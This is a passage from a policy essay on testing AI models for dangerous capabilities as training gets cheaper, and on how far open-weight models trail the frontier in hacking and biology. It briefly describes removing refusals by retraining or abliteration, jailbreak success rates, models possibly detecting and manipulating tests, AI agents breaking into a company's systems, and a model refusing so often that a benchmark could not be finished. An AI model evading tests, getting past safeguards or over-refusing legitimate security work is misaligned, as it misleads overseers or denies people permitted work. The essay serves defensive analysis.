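Scher also proposes that inspectors or their software review the code of training runs on large monitored clusters and look for new methods. This wouldn't depend on finding small experiments. A secret project could still develop a method on eight chips, but couldn't use it on a monitored cluster without risking discovery. The reviews would be most useful against improvements that save a lot of compute only in large runs. They would become less useful as the compute needed to train a capable model fell, because the project could eventually train its final model on unmonitored chips as well.

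## Testing a model before release when compute no longer predicts what it can do

If nobody can reliably find or limit small training runs, testing the resulting models matters more. Developers used to be able to forecast roughly what their next model could do from its training compute, so they knew when to start looking for dangerous capabilities. That forecast becomes less reliable when training methods change quickly.

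### Forecasting ability from planned compute

Developers can't afford to repeat their largest training runs, so they try to predict the result from smaller ones. They train a series of small models with the same methods, fit a curve to the prediction errors and extend it to the compute they plan to use. With the scaling law that Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson used, increasing compute from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP lowers the error from about 1.90 to 1.84, which means perplexity falls from 6.7 to 6.3.

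Prediction error is a better guide to ability than model size, because it also reflects how much text the model was trained on. To forecast a particular ability, though, the developer needs a second curve that relates compute to scores on tests of that ability. METR included this step in a sample safety framework for companies that haven't reached the frontier. The company would set cautious thresholds for ability and forecast how much training compute its models would need to exceed them.

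Both curves hold only if the methods stay the same. If a new method makes training ten times as efficient, a run of 10^24 FLOP produces the model the developer expected from 10^25. The developer can repeat the small runs with the new method, but they will understate the improvement if it saves more compute at larger scales, as the move to the Transformer did. A forecast of pre-training error also leaves out any abilities reinforcement learning adds.

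### Putting many tests on one scale

A single benchmark is a poor basis for a forecast. Models score close to zero on it for a long time, then improve quickly, and soon get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that each score follows the same kind of formula:

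score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

If α is 4, a model one unit below the benchmark's difficulty scores about 2%, and a model half a unit below scores 12%. The best models were gaining about 0.55 units a year, so their score would take most of a year to rise from 2% to 12% and roughly another year to reach 50%. Someone watching only this benchmark would see almost no change and then a sudden jump, although the underlying capability had risen steadily.

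On the combined scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Capability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, so compute helps predict a model's general level. Across the three generations of Llama that Ho and colleagues used, tenfold more compute added between 0.28 and 0.46 units. They also found that capability correlates closely with the length of the tasks a model can complete. By their conversion, tenfold more compute would make those tasks 2.8 to 5.5 times as long, which is a useful but wide forecast of general ability.

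A model's overall capability score is less informative about particular skills. Given their overall scores, Claude models did better than expected on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse than expected on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. An evaluator who used the overall score to judge hacking ability could therefore have underestimated Claude.

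Ho and colleagues also found that extending the existing trend from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's models. They chose that date as the worst case because it came just before the first reasoning models, and every model that advanced the frontier afterwards was a reasoning model. Across the whole record, they found that progress sped up around April 2024, when yearly gains rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units. A trend can predict the next model reasonably well while methods improve gradually, but it can't predict when somebody will introduce a very different method.

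### Test schedules based on effective compute

In the first company safety frameworks, developers tried to account for better training methods by measuring effective compute instead of counting operations. They intended to test for dangerous capabilities each time effective compute grew by a certain factor. In September 2023, Anthropic planned to track this growth through measures such as prediction error on a test set.

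Anthropic set its tests for every fourfold increase in effective compute. OpenAI chose every twofold increase, in a 2023 commitment quoted in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned tests for every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

The table shows how often each factor would require a test. The first growth rate combines a fourfold yearly increase in training compute with a threefold gain in efficiency, and the second uses the same increase in compute but a tenfold gain in efficiency. The third is twice as fast as the first on a logarithmic scale.

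| Original framework | Test after growth of | At 12× a year | At 40× a year | At 144× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2× | 3.3 months | 2.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4× | 6.7 months | 4.5 months | 3.3 months |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6× | 8.7 months | 5.8 months | 4.3 months |

Unlike a legal threshold in FLOP, a schedule like this requires tests sooner when efficiency improves faster, so a developer can't avoid them by training a better model with fewer operations.

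A developer that schedules tests by effective compute has to know how much its efficiency has improved before it has tested the model. Suppose it doubles the number of training operations and believes its new methods are equivalent to another doubling. It expects effective compute to grow fourfold and plans a single test at the end. If the methods are equivalent to 3.5 times the compute, effective compute has grown sevenfold. Measuring prediction error during training would reveal part of the mistake, but not the gains from reinforcement learning or better tools.

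To allow for some error, Anthropic aimed to design tests that would give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which it expected danger. A model just below the warning level could then grow fourfold before its next test and still be at only two-thirds of the dangerous level, which left a 1.5-fold margin for mistakes. The sevenfold jump in the example would take that model past the dangerous level. Testing time could also use up the margin. Anthropic later aimed to finish a full assessment within about a month, and total compute grows by half in the last month of a steady three-month training run.

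In its October 2024 review of the policy's first year, Anthropic acknowledged that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer. It couldn't predict the buffer confidently with the techniques it had, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but thought it might need proper predictions later.

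Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had the most detailed rule on when to test a model. It still required full testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute, now measured on automated tests in areas relevant to risk. It also required testing once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods had built up. Anthropic counted these improvements in calendar time because it had no metric for their effect, and it called measuring effective compute an open research question.

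### What the companies use in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from July, has no such trigger. Instead, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. For a model used only inside the company, it adds this analysis within 30 days of deciding that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research. Effective compute now appears only in a footnote explaining what it would mean for AI progress to double in speed.

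Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) requires an assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, though it may exempt low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. A later version needs another full assessment only if it is materially more capable and the increase could undermine the company's reasons for considering the model safe. To decide this, Google DeepMind looks at the model's origin and size, the kinds of input it handles and its results on general benchmarks.

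OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) focuses on three areas of capability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on legal duties, notes that the company's own framework "does not depend on specific legal compute thresholds". OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) argues that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would tie the check to a stage of training, regardless of how much compute the stage used.

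Anthropic and Google DeepMind now rely largely on their own staff to decide whether a new model is notably more capable. This is more honest than setting a precise factor that nobody could measure, but it gives outsiders less to check, because under a fourfold rule an auditor could at least ask for the calculation. In February 2026, Anthropic said it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

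Testing revealed a dangerous capability in OpenAI's Astra model, but the company, though well funded, took more than three weeks to go from a suspicion to a firm judgement. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, 2026, announced that the company couldn't rule out a critical level of hacking ability in the model. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, from expert assessments and several days of internal tests. By September 1 it had run more tests and concluded, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that the model did reach that level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

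### Why a test result goes out of date

A test result describes a model used with particular prompts, tools and an amount of computation for each answer. Changing these or training the model a little more may let it do things it couldn't do in the test. Anthropic's 2023 policy tried to allow for this by treating a model as dangerous if additions costing less than 1% of the original training would give it a dangerous capability.

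In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues expressed the value of such additions as a compute-equivalent gain, the extra training compute that would have improved the model by the same amount. The 5- to 20-fold range that Kembery cites comes from their work.

On the capability scale, Ho and colleagues rate GPT-4o at 1.77 and o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model, at 2.28. If OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o with little extra training compute, as Epoch AI assumed, the change raised capability by 0.51 units. At the average rate for the Llama models, getting the same gain from scale alone would have taken about 21 times as much compute. Calculated separately for each of the three Llama generations, the figure ranges from 13 to 70. The estimate is crude because OpenAI hasn't confirmed how it built o1, its models may respond to compute differently from Meta's, and the gain combines the effects of new training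 and longer reasoning. Still, it suggests that the older range was not too high, and that one change of method can produce a gain that large.

Longer reasoning is the easiest of these changes to include in a test. OpenAI published GPT-5.6's results as a curve across different levels of reasoning effort instead of a single score. If the curve is still rising at the highest level tested, an attacker willing to pay for more computation may get further than the testers did. Google DeepMind also tries to test models with extra inference compute and suitable scaffolding, software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps.

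Future improvements are harder to include in pre-release tests because nobody has invented them yet. A company that runs a model on its own machines can retest it after adding a tool or a better prompting method. Once the weights are public, anyone can make such improvements, and the developer may never learn of them.

### Choosing a safety margin

The usual remedy is to act before a model reaches the dangerous level. One way to choose the size of the margin is to multiply three factors:

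M = g × e × u

Here g is the growth in effective compute before the next test, e is the possible gain from later additions to the model, and u allows for measurement error. Anthropic's original margin of 6 fits this formula with g = 4, u = 1.5 and e = 1. It therefore did not allow for later additions, and Anthropic relied on tests every three months to catch them. With the 2023 range for e, the margin would have to be between 30 and 120.

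Margins this large would make developers add safeguards months before they expect to need them. At the average rate for the Llama models, a sixfold margin corresponds to 0.30 units of capability, a 30-fold margin to 0.57 and a 120-fold margin to 0.80. The best models gained 0.55 units a year, so these margins equal about 7, 12 and 17 months of progress. A developer using the largest margin would have to add safeguards almost a year and a half before it expected its models to be dangerous, and many of the models it restricted would turn out to be harmless.

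The right margin also depends on how the developer releases the model. For a hosted model, e only has to cover the additions that people might make before the next test, so frequent testing allows a smaller margin. For an open-weight model, the developer may plan no further training, which makes g equal to 1, but e has to cover everything that anyone will learn to do with the model for as long as people use it. If someone steals a hosted model, e has to cover just as much. In 2025, Anthropic included some room for a thief to improve a stolen model in the months after a test, although it said such effects were very difficult to estimate.

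A developer could estimate e by taking a model it tested a year ago, adding today's best prompts, tools and fine-tuning, and repeating the tests. The change in score would show how much a year of such improvements was worth. This would work well for gradual improvements but wouldn't have prepared anyone for reasoning models. A year at the faster pace that began in 2024 added 0.34 units more than a year at the old pace. That difference alone is equivalent to using about seven times the compute, which is more than Anthropic's original buffer allowed for.

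Since 2025, Google DeepMind has reserved the option to test more often or trigger its warnings earlier if progress makes the margin too small. That requires noticing the change in time. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the pace of progress and found that their method took two to three months to detect it when the data had realistic noise. The method also raised false alarms in 38% of simulations on average when the pace hadn't changed. So if a developer adjusts its margin only after progress speeds up, the margin will probably be too small for a few months.

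### Scores that are too high or too low

Cheap training methods can also make test scores misleading. Epoch AI found that when DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, the apparent saving in pre-training compute was severalfold on GPQA's science questions but several orders of magnitude on the MATH problems. An evaluator who knew only the MATH score could mistake a distilled model for one trained with hundreds of times more compute.

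Epoch AI suspects that distilled models are more likely than others to be tuned to particular benchmarks and to do less well in general. If so, their benchmark scores exaggerate how broadly capable they are. This is more reassuring for harms that require many kinds of knowledge, such as planning and carrying out a biological attack, than for hacking, where a model may need only one well-developed skill. A model with a mediocre average score can still be dangerous if its builder trained it in that skill.

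Scores can also be too low. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may seem unable to carry them out, so Anthropic's 2025 policy called for tests on versions without this training. Testers may also miss abilities by leaving out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. In its review of 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out such techniques, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. If a leading company with a dedicated team can make this mistake, a small company releasing its first capable model probably will too.

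Attackers may try harder than testers to draw out a model's dangerous abilities. Google DeepMind accepts that others could put in much more effort than it does in its assessments, except in AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try significantly harder. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic warns that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing, in which case a low score might not reflect what the model can do.

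Comparing a model's results across tests can catch some of these errors. An evaluator can estimate a model's overall capability from many benchmarks, use that estimate to predict its score on each, and look for large gaps between predicted and actual scores. A model that does far better than predicted in mathematics and worse elsewhere has probably had specialised training. If a model that writes excellent code scores unexpectedly low on a hacking test, that is a reason to test it again with better tools. The method works only for benchmarks with plenty of data. Predictions explained about 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and new tests of dangerous abilities often have far fewer.

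### Many models and few evaluators

All this testing requires staff. The European Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team of six needs a month to examine one model thoroughly. The unit could then complete 72 examinations a year if its staff did nothing else. Testing 30 models twice a year would take 60 examinations, which the unit could just manage, but testing 100 models twice a year would take 200.

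For the largest models, the unit can often check the provider's own tests instead of starting from scratch. It gets no such help with models below the compute threshold, where most of the new models made possible by cheaper training fall. One developer can also release several of these models at once, as DeepSeek did when it distilled R1 into several sizes.

Evaluators can save time by testing in stages. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed for a simple multiple-choice test first, with a thorough examination only for models that did well on it. Its current policy lets it analyse similar models together. Both methods are sensible when there are many models to test, but a quick first test can miss a narrow skill it doesn't cover, and evaluators can waste time examining models that somebody has tuned to do well on it.

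Thorough testing depends on experts who are hard to find. In 2023, Anthropic expected testers to spend at least many dozens of hours on each topic trying to get dangerous help from a model, and wanted world-class experts to do this work. It also suggested experiments comparing people who have access to the model with similar people who don't. Automated tests can reduce some of the work, but cheaper training doesn't increase the number of experts in pathogens or industrial control systems.

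Cheaper training also helps evaluators. Distillation takes so little compute that a public institute could make its own distilled models and see which dangerous skills carry over. It could also fine-tune the same open model with different budgets and measure how quickly its abilities grow, which would replace some of the guesswork about safety margins. Other groups could afford to repeat the study. Large developers already use smaller training runs in a similar way. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI said it had put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it studied how models behaved in smaller runs.

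The reply is strongest for learning how training affects a model and which tests can be trusted. It is much weaker for the backlog, because building test models adds work for the same staff. Results from small models may also not hold for large ones, for the same reason that forecasts from small runs may not. An institute with a small budget would have to wait years before it could train a model as capable as today's large ones, and the leading models would be more capable by then. Its model would be more useful for understanding what smaller builders were releasing at that point, and they would be the source of most untested models.

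## How long defenders have after a capability first appears

Testing a leading model for dangerous capabilities helps only if somebody acts on the results before similar models are widely available. The defence window is the time available to do this, from when a leading developer first has a model with a dangerous capability until anyone can download a model with the same capability. Pilz and colleagues' account of how capabilities spread implies that there will usually be such a window, but does not give its length.

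In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated software exploits from start to finish by itself. The company gave the model only to trusted defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). These defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In August, Zhipu released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Anthropic considers similarly capable.

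A restricted release makes a lasting difference only if defenders use the extra time to repair their software. If Anthropic had shown the model to nobody, it would still have delayed some attacks by a few months, but the attackers would then have faced the same unrepaired software.

Defenders also get less time for repairs than the full gap between the first model with a capability and the first open-weight model that matches it. Suppose that gap is five months, or about 22 weeks. If the first model's developer needs three weeks to establish what it can do, as OpenAI did with Astra, and another four to choose partners and give them access, about 15 weeks remain for repairs.

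### How far open models trail in general ability

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. It put the average at four months for January to May 2026.

For each day, Epoch AI takes the open-weight model with the highest score so far on its capabilities index and finds the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The lag is the number of days from that date to the day being measured. Epoch AI then averages the daily lags.

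The estimated lag depends on how "significantly better" is defined. Epoch AI repeatedly resamples its benchmark scores at random and recalculates the index. It counts an open model as having caught up if the model comes out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations, even though that model is probably a little worse. When Epoch AI instead requires the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag for 2026 grows from four months to six.

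Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 shows why the choice of rule matters. It came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6, between OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). Because the margins of error for K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro overlap widely, the two can count as equal under the lenient rule but not under the strict one.

Even the strict figure may be too low. Epoch AI says open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were roughly four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Leading companies also don't release all their best models, so their real lead is longer than public comparisons show. Defenders can use that extra time only if the companies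 tell them about it.

Government testers have found similar lags. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with earlier American models. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's general ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. In May, CAISI had estimated that DeepSeek-V4-Pro was about eight months behind. On a public coding benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87%. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 42% and 61%. The two tests measure different skills, but the wider gap on the private one fits the suspicion about tuning.

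### How far they trail in hacking and biology

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has most directly measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, it gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as finding flaws and breaking encryption. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models released four months earlier.

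AISI also used a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. AISI did little to get the best performance from the open models, which probably made their lag look slightly longer than it was.

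Good results on general benchmarks don't guarantee equal skill at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested the model that had come close to the frontier in July. In 41 exploit-writing tasks, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious kind of success. The best models did so in 20 tasks on average. On The Last Ones, K3 completed 17 steps on average and the best American models completed 28.5, although K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts.

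Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, closed much of that gap within months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the October model matched Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, though neither completed the hardest one. AISI concludes that open-weight models' lag has stayed roughly the same since July, while the ability available to everyone has risen. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similar lag on Epoch AI's separate index of hacking ability.

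| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 under the strict rule) |
| CAISI | General ability, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8 months |
| CAISI | General ability, GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
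| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Hacking, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 months to launch, 5 to published weights |

There is much less evidence on biology. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested. But CAISI didn't check whether those answers were correct, so the test didn't measure the model's ability in biology. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its hacking results.

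### Why the lag is so short

Cheaper training is one reason defenders have little time, since it lets a second company build a similar model soon after the first. Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5, and scored slightly lower on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI estimates that training K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about an eleventh of its speculative figure for GPT-5. If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell tenfold a year, an elevenfold reduction would take nearly 13 months. If it fell sixtyfold a year, the reduction would take about seven months. K2.5 came close to GPT-5 sooner than both rates would predict, so the compute requirement may have fallen unusually fast in this case, or GPT-5 may have used more compute than it needed to reach its level of ability.

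But after a second company develops a capability, defenders may still have time before everyone else gets it. If Moonshot and Zhipu kept their weights private, most people could use the models only through the companies' own services, which can block misuse. Outsiders without a large budget would have to wait until they could afford to train something similar, but publishing the weights removes that wait.

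Publishing a model's weights is a separate decision from launching it, and companies sometimes delay publication. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November, so this delay accounts for one of the five months in AISI's comparison. Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Governments that want to give defenders more time could ask for longer delays, which would be much easier to check than a ban on efficiency research. But companies in other countries would still have to agree to them.

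Falling prices for running a model also matter, because they let more people afford to use a published one. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of running AI (not training it) to reach a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the cost falls by a factor of 2.4 in four months and 4.5 in seven, so an attack that only a well-funded group could afford to repeat many times when the window opened may be cheap by the time it closes.

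Open-weight models often start out cheaper as well. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost AISI's testers $12.50 per task and DeepSeek-V4-Pro cost an estimated $0.28. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro on AISI's networks cost about $42. At that price, $10,000 would pay for nearly 240 successful attacks. If prices then fell at Epoch AI's rate for a year, it would pay for about 3,100.

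People usually have to rent chips to run models this large, but Epoch AI has found that the best models that run on a single consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. This second lag matters because a hosting company might notice a customer using a model to attack hospitals, but nobody else needs to see what a model does on someone's own gaming computer. Small models are often distilled and may be tuned to benchmarks, though, so they could be further behind on difficult practical work than on benchmarks.

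### Why a released model can't be recalled

When someone finds a prompt that gets around a hosted model's safeguards, the company can add a filter or ban the user the same day. These measures don't always work. According to The Next Web, the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of prompts that worked as general-purpose jailbreaks on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the companies can fix each of those weaknesses for every user at once.

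When a developer publishes a model's weights, people make copies that the developer can't find or change. The developer can remove the original download and publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch. The main difference from an ordinary software update is that most people want the repaired version of their web browser, whereas someone using a model to attack others has good reason to keep the old one.

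Built-in refusals offer limited protection because anyone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing, or use abliteration, which suppresses the internal signals that lead to a refusal. Attackers often don't need to modify the model. In Anthropic's tests, simple methods got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved building exploits, presumably because legitimate security researchers do the same work.

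Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it competes with Zhipu. But CAISI and AISI, which don't compete with any developer, also found that the Chinese open-weight models they tested refused almost none of their requests to carry out attacks.

A mistaken decision to publish a model's weights is therefore permanent. If testers miss a dangerous capability in a hosted model, the developer can restrict the model when somebody discovers it. The developer of an open-weight model may be the last to learn of such a discovery, and by then the capability is already public and defenders have no time left to prepare.

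### Finding a software flaw doesn't fix it

Leading developers will normally have stronger models than attackers who rely on open weights. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks the best models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, if the best open model is four to seven months behind, the leading model can complete tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long.

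This head start should help defenders most in software. The skill that lets an attacker find a flaw also lets a defender find it first. Once the maintainers have repaired the flaw and users have installed the update, a later attacker gains nothing from discovering it. Copying the repair to millions of computers also costs almost nothing.

But defenders lose the advantage if the repair comes too late. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities through Glasswing, which shows how quickly AI can discover flaws. That figure doesn't measure how many of the flaws maintainers repaired before GLM-5.3 came out.

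A stronger model speeds up only part of defenders' work. After it finds a flaw, the maintainers have to confirm the flaw, write a fix, check that the fix doesn't break anything else and publish it. Users then have to install it. AI can help write and test the fix, but many maintainers are volunteers with other jobs, and a model that finds more flaws doesn't help maintainers who are already overwhelmed. Installation can also take time, because a hospital, for example, may need to keep old equipment running while it arranges an update.

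Repairing most of the flaws may not be enough either. Suppose, hypothetically, that a program has 20 flaws, each sufficient for an attack, and that defenders have an independent 95% chance of repairing each one in time. The chance that they repair all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Defenders do better when an attack needs several flaws in sequence, because repairing any one of them stops it. This is a good reason to start with the flaws that many different attacks need.

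### When repairs give the flaw away

Publishing a fix can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. The time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users is called the patch gap. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether an open-weight model could take advantage of this gap in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*.

GLM-5.3 received only information that was public when each version of the Firefox browser came out, including fixes that Mozilla, its maker, had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out what the fixes were for and built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker. The visitor only had to open the page. The attack worked against all six versions released between September 17 and October 26 and cost about $1,000 in compute per version. The fastest attempt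 took 12 hours.

Building the test setup and trying out methods had cost more than $100,000, so a first attack would have cost much more than $1,000. After similar spending, the model still couldn't compromise Chrome. The attacks on the newest Firefox versions also needed a second flaw that nobody had published. Ament and colleagues reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on October 27. The fix probably made further attacks of this kind harder.

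The experiment matters for restricted release because a programme like Glasswing produces many fixes. If maintainers publish them weeks before delivering them to users, attackers with weaker models get a list of places to look. Firefox and Chrome now issue updates every week, but that is still much longer than 12 hours. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and moving them from test versions to the public release more quickly. Closed code gives only partial protection, since Anthropic has shown that Mythos can recover the same kind of information from Windows updates.

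For that reason, defenders would probably do better to spend some of the window speeding up updates than finding more flaws. A faster update system protects users against flaws nobody has found yet, including those next year's models will find. Ament and colleagues don't claim to know whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

### Why a stronger model may not help after a biological attack

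Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) note in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* that developers and government institutes now treat a major AI-assisted terrorist attack, whether cyber, biological or chemical, as a credible concern.

In biology, a leader's stronger model may come too late to prevent the harm. If a weaker model can help someone make a dangerous pathogen, it can still do so after better models appear. Defenders can't make people immune by issuing an update, so they have to detect the outbreak, then develop, test and manufacture a vaccine or treatment and get it to each person, while the infection continues to spread.

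AI can speed up the work of designing a defence, but design may be a small part of the delay. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020. US regulators authorised it in December, after the company tested it on thousands of volunteers. A far better AI model would have saved very little of that time unless it also sped up the trials and the construction of factories.

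The attacker also chooses when to act and needs to succeed only once. A software company can often restore its data from a backup after an attack, but deaths are irreversible, so defenders in biology have to do more of their work before attackers gain the capability. Even so, a biological risk isn't always greater than a cyber risk, because biological attackers still need materials and laboratory skills, and a cyberattack on a hospital or power grid can also kill people.

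Companies that make DNA for laboratories can screen orders by comparing each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. If a developer finds that its model can help someone disguise a dangerous sequence, it can warn these companies and help them test new screening methods before others have a similar model. Better screening can spread as quickly as any other software update, but it protects people only if nearly all suppliers use it, because an attacker will look for one that doesn't.

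Governments could also use the time to monitor more widely for outbreaks, stockpile protective equipment and arrange how to test and manufacture vaccines. Four to seven months is long enough to change screening software or assign responsibilities, but not to build a vaccine factory. A government that waits for a warning about a particular model before starting that kind of work will probably be too late.

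Governments can also use developers' warnings to prepare for open-weight models, which often escape formal review. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework covers certain closed models but apparently not open ones so far. When a leading developer reports a new capability, a government can treat the report as notice that an open-weight model with the same capability may follow within about half a year, even if nobody tells the government about that model.

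### The argument that openness arms defenders

A restricted release helps the organisations the developer chooses to give access to. A small hospital, a volunteer who maintains widely used software, or a government on poor terms with the developer's government may get no access. Anyone, including these defenders, can use an open-weight model. They can also adapt it to their own systems and keep sensitive data on their own machines, and no company can later change their copy or take it away.

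Hugging Face, the site for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems able to stop one attack can stop millions more. Safeguards on closed models can hinder criminals, but they can also hinder a security team in the middle of an incident, because defensive tasks often look like attacks. SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so often.

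Independent research needs open weights too. AISI relies on them for some of its studies of how models work internally. Ament and colleagues used an open-weight model to find a flaw in how Firefox delivers updates, which has since been fixed for everyone. Companies also release open-weight models for defense. Cisco's search code for vulnerabilities, and a small one from Mistral filters harmful text and images.

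Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls Delangue's claim overstated and thinks companies shouldn't publish dangerous capabilities. Papadatos argues that attackers adapt faster than their targets, since a criminal group can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. This is plausible for software, where a repair has to go through several steps before it protects anyone. If defenders already know about more flaws than they can fix, another model that finds flaws helps them less than it helps an attacker who needs only one flaw.

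The argument for openness is strongest when a capability has mainly defensive or general uses, or when defenders have already had time to prepare for it. It is also much stronger for software than for biology. Thousands of organisations have to find and fix flaws in their own systems, but very few people need detailed help with dangerous pathogens to protect the public, and a developer can give those few supervised access.

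A staged release would keep many of the benefits. The developer would first give the model to a broad group of defenders, including small organisations and foreign ones, and publish the weights once the most important repairs had reached users. Zhipu's two-week delay was a small step in this direction, but OpenAI needed longer than that just to establish what Astra could do. A longer delay would work only if other developers with similar models also waited, because defenders lose their head start as soon as one of them publishes.
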